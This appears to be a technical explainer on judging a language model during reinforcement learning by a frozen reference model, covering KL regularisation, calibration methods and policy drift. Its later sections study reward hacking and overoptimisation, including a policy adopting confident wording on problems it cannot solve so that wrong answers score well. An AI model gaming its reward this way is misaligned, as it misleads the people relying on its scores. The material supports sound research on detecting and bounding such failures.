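# Judging a language model in training by a frozen reference model: calibration, consistency signals and policy drift

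## What a reference model is and how it can judge another model's outputs

A reference model is a frozen or earlier copy of a language model in training. Developers usually make the copy just before reinforcement learning begins and keep its weights fixed while they train the other copy, called the online policy. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here, the action is the next piece of text.) Because the two start out identical, the reference model preserves the online policy's behaviour from before this training, and a training method can judge new outputs against it. The reference model can supply a probability, a measure of confidence, an answer for the online policy to match, a scale for the reward, or a prediction of the next word.

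A frozen judge is attractive because its standard stays fixed while the model it judges is trained. But training also moves the online policy away from the frozen copy. After enough updates, the policy writes text that the copy would rarely or never write, and the copy's scores may no longer track the quality of that text. This growing difference between the two models' output distributions is called drift, and it causes most of the problems with frozen judges.

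### The training loop

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens already written (the prefix), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampler draws one token and adds it to the prefix, and the calculation repeats until the response is complete.

Reinforcement learning puts this process inside a loop. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into generation, assessment and training. In generation, the online policy samples responses to a batch of prompts. Assessment then gives each response a reward, a number meant to measure its quality. The reward may come from a program that compares the final answer with the gold answer (the known correct one), or from a reward model, a separate network trained to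 predict human preferences. Training changes the weights so that responses with high rewards become more probable, and the loop starts again with the new weights.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used update rule, compares several responses to the same prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The calculation is the same whatever the source of the rewards, so a number computed with a reference model can replace a checker's verdict.

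The reference model is used in the assessment stage. In the standard setup that Besta and colleagues describe, it is a snapshot of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and before any reinforcement learning. It assigns a log-probability to every token in each finished response. This requires no gradients, but the reference model must still process every response in full. Some methods replace the snapshot with a lagged copy whose weights slowly follow those of the online policy.

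### Log-probability and KL divergence

In an example with illustrative numbers, the problem is "What is 17 × 24?" and the gold answer is 408. The online policy responds "340 + 68 = 408", which we count as five tokens.

Suppose the reference model gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The third is low because this reference model tends to miscalculate 17 × 4 as 58, so after "340 +" it gives "58" a probability of 0.6 and "68" only 0.3. The probability of the whole response is the product, about 0.175. Such products become very small for long responses, so practitioners add natural logarithms instead. Here the logarithms are −0.22, −0.11, −1.20, −0.11 and −0.11, and their sum, about −1.74 before rounding, is the log-probability of the response. If the online policy gives each token 0.9, its log-probability is −0.53. The difference, 1.22, is the log-ratio, which means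 the online policy is about 3.4 times as likely as the reference model to write this response.

KL divergence is the average of that log-ratio over the responses that the online policy produces:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y a response, π the online policy and π_ref the reference model. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that the estimate takes little code. The code samples a response from the policy, sums the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, and subtracts the reference model's sum from the policy's. To calculate an exact value, suppose that only two responses are possible, one ending in 408 and one in 398. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and the online policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.75), or about 0.95. It would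 be zero if the models agreed. The order of the models also matters, because swapping them, so that the average is over the reference model's responses, gives 1.19.

### The KL-regularised objective

The oldest use of the reference model in this setting is as a restraint. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started the policy as a copy of a language model, trained it on a reward learned from human choices, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the KL divergence so that the policy would not move too far from the original. Many later methods share the objective, though Lambert notes that several recipes of 2026 drop the penalty:

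maximise E_{y∼π} [ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward is r, and β sets the price of drift. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

This is because substituting π* into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest exactly when π equals π*.

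The optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. A large β makes this factor nearly the same for every response, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β lets the reward dominate. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses to a prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't affect which of two responses to the same prompt ranks higher.

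Suppose that, in the two-response example, 408 earns a reward of 1 and 398 a reward of 0. With β = 1, the weight on 408 is 0.25 × e, about 0.68, and the weight on 398 stays at 0.75. Z is therefore 1.43, and the optimal policy answers 408 only 48% of the time, despite a perfect reward. With β = 0.25, that share rises to 95%.

Under this formula, two responses with equal rewards keep the odds the reference model gave them, and a response it gave zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. The reference model contributes a prior, a starting estimate of which responses are likely. In this example, all the information about correctness came from the reward.

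### Calibration

A log-probability measures how likely a model was to write something. This or any other confidence score can be read as evidence of correctness only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this ideal. An evaluator groups answers by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those (75%) are right, a gap of 0.15. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.6, and 26 of them (65%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

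A low ECE does not by itself make confidence useful for judging answers. The same model could give all 100 answers a confidence of 0.71, its overall accuracy. Its ECE would then fall to zero, but its confidence would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on both the model and the set of answers, so it can change when another model writes the answers.

### Five ways to judge a response

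The subject has no settled name. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) calls training on a model's own signals "Reinforcement Learning from Internal Feedback", while related work appears under self-training, self-distillation and KL regularisation. Papers also use similar terms for different things. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "generation consistency" to mean that, for the optimal policy above, r(x,y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) has the same value for every response to a prompt. Here, a consistency signal is any reward, penalty or target that measures how closely an output agrees with the reference model's predictions, beliefs or answers.

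The simplest signal is the probability of the output. The reference model gives "340 + 68 = 408" a log-probability of −1.74. It would give the mistaken "340 + 58 = 398" −1.05, assuming it again assigns each of the last two tokens a probability of 0.9. A judge that rewarded only this number would therefore favour the mistaken output.

Confidence is a different quantity, because it depends on how sharply the reference model's predictions concentrate as it processes the output, whichever tokens they favour. Zhao, Kang and colleagues use self-certainty, the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution U to the model's next-token distribution:

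self-certainty = (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( U ‖ p(· | x, y_<t) )

The sum runs over the positions t of the response, |y| is its length, and y_<t is the prefix before position t. Their main method takes p from the online policy, while a comparison run takes it from a fixed base model, which is the case that matters for a frozen judge. The example can be worked by hand if the vocabulary is reduced to four candidates at each position and any unassigned probability is shared equally. The five positions then score 0.70, 1.19, 0.54, 1.19 and 1.19, for an average of 0.96. The mistaken response gets the same score if the later predictions are equally sharp, because the reference model's distribution at the third position is the same whether the policy goes on to write "68" or "58". The choice affects the score only through the predictions at later positions.

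A method can also judge only the final answer and ignore the working. The reference model answers the problem several times, and its most frequent answer becomes a pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct without a gold answer to check it against. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most frequent one and 0 otherwise. They usually take the vote among the online policy's current responses, but in one experiment they collected the votes from a fixed base model and stored them before training. If the correct answer is 408, but six of eight reference responses end in 398 and two in 408, the online policy earns 0 for answering 408.

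Ranking needs an outside reward as well as a reference model. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace a response's raw reward with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher:

R_q(x,y) = Pr_{y′∼π_ref} { R(x,y′) ≤ R(x,y) }

Suppose a reward model gives the online policy's response 0.7 and gives eight reference responses 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Six of the eight score no higher than 0.7, so the quantile reward is 0.75. The reward model judges quality, and the reference model's responses show how good that score is for this particular prompt, so 0.7 would be a poor result on a prompt where the reference responses mostly score 0.9.

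The most detailed signal is a prediction for every token. In self-distillation, a teacher and a student start from the same model, and the teacher receives something extra in its prompt. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, illustrate this with a calculus problem: the student sees only the question, while the teacher's prompt also contains a worked solution and a request to solve the problem afresh. The teacher writes nothing. It processes the student's response in a single pass and produces a next-token distribution at each position, and training reduces the divergence

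(1/|y|) Σ_t D( p_teacher(· | x, c, y_<t) ‖ p_student(· | x, y_<t) )

where c is the extra context. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, keep the teacher at the initial weights, which makes it a reference model with a longer prompt. In the multiplication problem, a reference model without extra context would pull the online policy from "68" towards "58". With a worked solution in its prompt it might put 0.95 on "68" and reinforce the correct step instead.

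### Scoring text and supplying a target

To measure probability or confidence, the reference model scores text that the online policy wrote. Its weights are fixed, but the text changes with every policy update, and training pushes the policy towards whatever text scores highly. Freezing the weights does not stop the policy from finding text that scores well for bad reasons.

A stored pseudo-label is fixed before the policy generates anything, so the policy's text can't change it, however strange that text becomes. This removes one route to a false reward, but a wrong label stays wrong. If the stored label for 17 × 24 is 398, the policy gets no reward for learning to answer 408. The reference rewards used to compute a quantile score are also fixed when a method samples and scores the reference responses in advance, as Matrenok and colleagues do. Only the scale is then protected from changes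 in the policy, because the reward model must still score each new response.

Token-by-token teaching falls between the two. The teacher supplies a target, but computes it from a prefix that the policy has written. In the example, the reference model assigns most of its probability to "58" after "340 +". After "340 + 68 =", however, it assigns 0.9 to "408", an answer it reaches in only two of its own eight attempts. Talaei and colleagues observed the same effect in training. Given prefixes sampled from the student, the teacher predicts much as the student does, which leaves it less to correct later in a response. Letting the teacher write the whole response in advance restores a fixed target, but the student then practises on prefixes that it may never produce on its own.

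## When the reference model's confidence matches correctness

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, tends to produce calibrated probabilities because of the loss it minimises. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that, across many questions the model cannot tell apart, one answer is right 70% of the time and its only rival 30%. Giving the likelier answer a probability of 0.7 results in an average loss of 0.61, while giving it 0.95 results in 0.93. The average loss is lowest at 0.7, so minimising it moves the model's probability towards the frequency with which the answer is right.

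Suppose a model is rewarded for correct answers and chooses between two, one of which is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. If it gives the likelier answer with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Training on this reward alone therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time. A KL penalty weakens this push but does not reverse it. This account is a simplification. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists other proposed causes of overconfidence, including biased reward models and overlap between fine-tuning and pre-training data, and treats the mechanism as an open question.

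Even a pre-trained model is calibrated only under some conditions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities for the answer letters when the prompt showed lettered options, and adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

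### What later training does to confidence

Kadavath and colleagues also tried a policy that they had trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback. It looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three different evaluations. A temperature τ divides the model's logits, the raw scores z that it converts into probabilities:

p_i(τ) = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

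With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a confidence of 90% to 71%. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model's top answer doesn't change.

The formula for the optimal policy in the previous section suggests when one temperature is enough. Suppose the reward for each answer rises in proportion to its log-probability under the reference model, so that r = a log π_ref. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + a/β, which is the reference distribution at a lower temperature. Dividing the policy's logits by 1 + a/β restores the original probabilities exactly. Real rewards also favour some answers to which the reference model gave little probability, and no single temperature can undo that. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration too much for this kind of correction.

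Later work measured how calibration worsened across the stages of post-training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. ECE was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and 25.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For Olmo2-7B on the trivia set TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues found 16.3%, 19.6% and 21.2% after the same three stages. In both models, most of the miscalibration was present before reinforcement learning began.

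The reference model usually used as the judge is copied after supervised fine-tuning and may already be overconfident. Luo and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained, and found ECEs between 4.4% and 9.5% on MedMCQA. Most of the evidence for a well-calibrated reference model comes from models that have not been fine-tuned.

### Confidence in which answer?

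A reference model's confidence in its top answer is easily confused with the probability it gives to the trained model's answer. If the reference model gives four options probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05, and the trained model picks the third, the reference model's confidence is 0.60, but the probability it gives to the trained model's answer is 0.25.

Neither number necessarily equals the chance that the trained model is right. The 0.60 is the reference model's probability for a different answer, and would equal the 0.25 only if both models chose the same one. The 0.25 is for the trained model's answer, but it doesn't reflect the fact that another, possibly better, model picked that answer. If the reference model is calibrated, options it gives 25% are correct a quarter of the time over all questions, but they may be correct much more often when a more accurate model picks them.

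### Fitting a temperature where the models agree

Luo and colleagues built Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) on this last case. The method needs a set of questions but no gold answers. Both models assign probabilities to the options of each question, and DACA discards every question on which their top answers differ. On the rest, it searches for the one temperature that brings the post-trained model's distribution closest to the pre-trained model's:

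minimise over τ: Σ_{x: same top answer} KL( p_ref(·|x) ‖ softmax(z(x)/τ) )

The KL divergence here averages over the pre-trained model's probabilities, and z(x) stands for the post-trained model's logits. Suppose a question has two options and both models choose the same one, the pre-trained model with 75% confidence and the post-trained model with 95%. A temperature of 2.68 lowers the post-trained model's confidence to 75%. DACA then applies the fitted temperature to every question, including the disputed ones, so 90% confidence becomes 69%. After that, the developer no longer needs the pre-trained model.

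DACA and the other methods in this section calibrate a finished model rather than reward one in training, so the researchers tested these confidence scores when no policy was learning to raise them.

The case for discarding disputed questions rests on a short proof. Imagine a perfectly calibrated reference model, and copy its confidence to the post-trained model on every question. The reference model's average confidence equals its own accuracy, and copying gives the post-trained model the same average. The gap between the post-trained model's average confidence and its accuracy is therefore the difference between the two models' accuracies. On agreed questions they are both right or both wrong, so the whole difference comes from the disputed ones:

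gap = d × | A_ref − A_post |

Here d is the share of disputed questions, and A_ref and A_post are the two models' accuracies on those questions. The published formula multiplies by d but also averages over all questions, which would count d twice. The proof uses this overall gap instead of the binned ECE defined earlier. The conclusion still holds, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an overall average but not in ECE, so ECE can't be smaller than the gap.

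Suppose that, on questions where the two models disagree, the reference model is 35% confident and right 35% of the time, while the post-trained model is right 60% of the time. The two accuracies can't add up to more than 100%, since at most one of two different answers is correct. Copying the reference model's confidence makes the post-trained model 25 points underconfident on these questions. If these questions make up 40% of the set, the overall gap is 10 points.

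This example assumes that the reference model is calibrated on disputed questions alone, which good overall calibration does not guarantee. Suppose it is 60% confident on each of 100 questions and right on 60 of them. The two models agree on 70 of the questions, and their shared answer is right on 51. On the other 30, the reference model is right on only 9. Its 60% confidence is therefore too low when the models agree, where it is right 73% of the time, and too high when they disagree, where it is right 30% of the time. Agreement is evidence of correctness, and even a temperature fitted only to agreed questions can leave confidence too low on those questions.

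Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, DACA cut the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%. Ordinary temperature scaling, which fits τ to gold answers, reached 9.7% with the small labelled set available for each subject. DACA also works when the reference is not an earlier copy of the same model. On MedMCQA, Luo and colleagues used three small pre-trained models in turn to calibrate GPT-4o, and its ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%. The best-calibrated of the three gave the lowest ECE.

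### Putting disputed questions to use

Discarding disagreements can remove a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a post-trained model and its pre-trained version disagreed at a median rate of 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. They put disputed questions back into the fit a few at a time, each with full weight. ECE fell at first, was lowest when about 40% to 60% of the disputed questions had been restored, and rose again as the share approached 100%.

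The shared temperature rises because the two models sometimes prefer different answers. Suppose a question has two options and the reference model gives a probability of 0.4 to the answer that the post-trained model prefers. At any finite temperature, the post-trained model gives that answer more than half the probability, so the closest possible match is 0.5, at an infinite temperature. Enough questions like this raise the shared temperature and leave the post-trained model underconfident everywhere.

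Not every disagreement has this effect. The DACA paper states that the best temperature for a single question is infinite whenever the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. That holds for two options but can fail for three. In the SupportCal paper, Luo and colleagues derive the exact condition for a finite best temperature on one question. The average of the post-trained model's logits, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, must be higher than their plain average. With logits of 3, 2 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the weighted average is 2.2 and the plain average is 1.67. The best temperature is therefore finite, although the models disagree and 0.30 is below a third. For a set of questions, the same comparison applies to the weighted averages.

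SupportCal gives each agreed question a weight of 1 and each disputed question a weight between 0 and 1. To weight a disputed question, it divides the reference model's probability for the post-trained model's answer by the reference model's probability for its own top answer. If these are 0.3 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.6. SupportCal then computes the same ratio for a few other pre-trained models and multiplies the reference model's ratio by their average. If that average is 0.8, the question's weight is 0.48. Near-ties therefore get substantial weight, and sharp contradictions get almost none. The fit still targets the reference model's whole distribution.

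On 12 post-trained models tested on MedMCQA, the average ECE was 31.9% without calibration, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. On seven models tested on MathQA, the figures were 26.4%, 7.8% and 5.7%. Reordering the answer options and averaging the predictions, which requires no reference model, gave 7.5% on MathQA, slightly better than DACA. The additional pre-trained models SupportCal uses also seem to matter. For Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA, the ECE was 8.4% with weights from its own reference model alone and 6.1% with the full method, the same as DACA. But SupportCal selects the additional models that most support the post-trained model's answers, so their support is not an independent check.

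Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, applied the output layer to the hidden state at each layer of both models to get a provisional prediction. When the pre-trained and post-trained models agreed on an answer, their predictions stayed close through the layers, and the post-trained model ended up more confident. When they disagreed, their predictions diverged sharply at some intermediate layer.

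Their method, Dual-Align, fits one temperature to two targets. It matches the final distributions, as DACA does, but on all questions. It also takes the logit of the predicted answer at each layer from the point of separation onwards and measures how evenly these values spread across the layers, using their entropy. Overconfident answers tended to have unusually low entropy, so the method tries to match the pre-trained model's value. The sharper the separation on a question, the more the entropy target counts. The results on MMLU, as ECE in per cent, were:

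| Model | Uncalibrated | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted to gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, matching only the final distributions on all questions gave 10.3%, barely better than no calibration. This supports DACA's warning about disputed questions. Matching only the entropy gave 6.1%. The evidence for searching for the exact layer of separation is weaker, because starting three quarters of the way through the network did about as well, with a difference no larger than the spread between runs.

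### When improvement is certain

These methods work on average in tests, but none guarantees an improvement on a new set of questions. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies when a calibrated reference model guarantees an improvement without gold answers. In the paper's example, a stronger model gives an event a probability of 10% in half of all cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. The reference model always gives 50% and is calibrated, so the event must happen half the time. We can therefore tell, without seeing the outcomes, that the stronger model's two probabilities can't both be right.

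The method replaces the stronger model's forecasts with the nearest ones that are compatible with a calibrated reference model. If squared error measures the distance, 10% becomes 20% and 70% becomes 80%. The average squared error falls by 0.01 whenever the event happens half the time. No single temperature could make this correction, because one forecast moves towards 50% and the other away from it.

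Kong and colleagues prove that, for models that report full probability distributions, a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when no set of outcomes could make both models calibrated. If the reference model had always given 40%, both could have been calibrated, and no change to the stronger model's forecasts would have been safe. They tested the method on three families of 8-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, using the pre-trained version of each model as the reference. The method cut the instruction-tuned version's ECE by over 40% while preserving its accuracy. The guarantee weakens as the reference model's calibration error grows, and measuring that error requires at least a few gold answers.

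### Scoring the trained model's own text

Multiple-choice questions give both models the same short list of answers, but in free-form text the trained model may write something the reference model would never have generated. Tan and colleagues' method, BaseCal, therefore feeds the post-trained model's response to the pre-trained model, which serves as the reference, and averages the probabilities it gives to the response's tokens.

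On TriviaQA this cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 17.3% to 3.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 34.1% to 11.2%. On the other three sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 36–60% to 16–32%, while a temperature fitted to gold answers reached 5–13%. On MMLU, BaseCal had a lower ECE than DACA for all three models tested, so scoring the trained model's answer can be the better choice. BaseCal should do worse where post-training has greatly raised accuracy, because the trained model's choice then carries information that the pre-trained model's probability omits.

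BaseCal's tests used factual questions and did not cover long responses or complex reasoning. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) studied models that reason at length before answering, on mathematics and question-answering tasks, and report that confidence derived from a paired pre-trained model was poorly calibrated. Long reasoning may be part of the cause, since it contains many tokens with little bearing on the answer, and these can distort an average taken over the whole response.

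## Why a judge tested on the reference's outputs can fail on the policy's

A calibration test checks how well a judge's scores match the share of correct responses in one set of outputs. Before training, developers can run the test on the reference model's responses and find that 80% of those scoring 0.8 are correct. A frozen judge keeps giving each response the same score, but training changes how often the policy produces each response. The share of the policy's 0.8-scoring responses that are correct can therefore change.

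### Reweighting the reference model's outputs

Let c(x,y) be the judge's score for response y to prompt x, and let w be the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

w(x,y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Any average over the policy's outputs equals an average over the reference model's outputs in which each output counts w times. Applying this to the correct outputs with a score of c, then to all outputs with that score, and dividing gives

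P_π(correct | c) = E_ref[ w · 1(correct) | c ] / E_ref[ w | c ]

where 1(correct) is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. This is a derivation from first principles, not a finding from the literature. It assumes that both models answer the same prompts and that the reference model gives some probability to everything the policy writes.

Suppose the judge gives 100 reference outputs a score of 0.8, and 80 of them are right. Training then makes the 20 wrong ones five times likelier relative to the others. The wrong outputs now have a total weight of 100, compared with 80 for the right ones, so only 44% of the policy's outputs that score 0.8 are right. If training had instead made the right ones five times likelier, 95% would be right, and the judge would be underconfident.

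The same formula can be written as the old accuracy plus a correction:

P_π(correct | c) = P_ref(correct | c) + Cov_ref( w, 1(correct) | c ) / E_ref[ w | c ]

The judge therefore stays calibrated exactly when w is uncorrelated with correctness among outputs that share a score, so the size of the drift alone doesn't determine whether calibration holds. If the policy learned to answer in French, some values of w could be very large and the judge could still be calibrated, provided that the reference model's French answers were right as often as its English answers with the same score. In the 44% example, calibration fails even though the KL divergence would be only 0.31 if those 100 outputs represented everything the reference model writes.

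### Training on the score itself

Rewarding the policy with c might seem certain to spoil the score, but the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective leaves calibration intact within each prompt. This also follows from first principles. Setting the reward equal to c in the formula for the optimal policy gives

w(x,y) = exp(c(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

which depends only on the prompt and the score, not on whether the response is right. The ratio then cancels, leaving

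P_π(correct | x, c) = P_ref(correct | x, c)

Suppose half of the reference model's responses to a prompt score 0.8 and half score 0.4, and both scores are calibrated for that prompt. The reference model is right 60% of the time. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy gives 88% of its probability to the responses scoring 0.8 and is right 75% of the time, which matches its average score.

Real training can depart from this result in several ways. First, developers usually check calibration averaged over many prompts, but Z(x) differs between prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the highest score on both is 0.8. On the easy prompt, 90% of the reference model's responses score 0.8, and 85% of those are right. On the hard prompt, only 10% score 0.8, and 35% of those are right. Across both prompts, the responses scoring 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A policy trained hard on the score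 will always write such responses to both prompts, so its accuracy at that score will be the plain average of 85% and 35%, or 60%.

A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires a score to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a condition under which this property survives a change of distribution. For each function in the collection that defines the groups, the collection must also contain that function multiplied by the ratio of the new distribution to the old one, which is w for a policy in training. *HappyMap* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate this ratio without samples from the new distribution. The trained policy does not yet exist when developers first test the judge, so they would have to calibrate the score against a whole class of possible ratios and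 hope that training stays within it.

The highest scores cause a different problem, because the reference model may produce them too rarely for a test to cover. Suppose one reference output in 1,000 scores 1.0 and the rest score 0.6. With β = 0.05, the higher score multiplies an output's relative probability by e⁸, or about 3,000, so the optimal policy puts 75% of its probability on these rare outputs. A calibration test on 2,000 reference outputs would include about two of them. If only half of such outputs are right, both will still be right a quarter of the time, and the judge will look reliable at that score.

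Finally, the formula for the optimum adjusts each response separately, while a gradient update changes weights that all responses share. Rewarding one response also changes the probability of others that the policy never sampled and the judge never scored. Suppose many correct responses use confident wording and score well. The policy may start using that wording on problems it cannot solve, which makes some wrong, high-scoring responses far more likely. w is then higher for wrong outputs than for correct ones with the same score, as in the 44% example. A test on reference outputs can't reveal this change, so developers would have to measure calibration again on the policy's own outputs.

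### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of failure with a reward model as the judge. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then tracked the gold score as they optimised policies against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the initial policy writes n responses and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

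With enough optimisation, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 and returns to zero at a divergence of 25. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

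Best-of-n sampling changes no weights, so its failures can't come from learned changes that spread between responses. A response's chance of selection depends only on its prompt and the rank of its proxy score, so w is again a function of prompt and score. On each prompt, responses with a given proxy score therefore have the same average gold score as before selection. The decline must come from prompts on which the very highest proxy scores, which ordinary samples rarely reach, go with lower gold scores. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't cause it, because Gao and colleagues prove that with such noise and normally distributed gold scores, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score.

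KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.43 for n = 3 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues note that an update can increase KL through changes unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty had an effect like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

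The pattern can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit to KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M pairwise comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, then

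true gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this limit. With p = 1, increasing the data from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit set by the data by only about 8%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons, all between responses from a fixed reference policy. The square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, so collecting many more comparisons of reference outputs allows only a little more drift.

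### A guarantee based on correlation

The bound above assumes normally distributed rewards. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, need only the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They rescale both so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's outputs, and call their correlation r. For any policy that never produces what the reference policy could not,

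true gain ≥ (1/r) ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of w − 1 over the policy's outputs, which equals the variance of w over the reference policy's outputs. We define the error as the proxy minus r times the true reward. Over the reference policy's outputs, the error has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Its average over the policy's outputs is E_ref[(w − 1) · error], which is at most √((1 − r²) χ²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This average also equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, so rearranging gives the bound.

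With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.5 when χ² = 1 and at least −0.25 when χ² = 4. In the second case, the policy could be worse than the reference despite its higher proxy reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

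For the same two cases it gives 0.8 and −0.24. The two bounds cross zero at the same point, so neither guarantees an improvement unless the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) χ²). This condition can be hard to meet, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². If r is 0.8, the proxy gain must be more than 60% of the maximum possible at the policy's level of drift. If r is 0.4, the value Liu and colleagues selected by grid search for their language-model experiment, it must be more than 92%.

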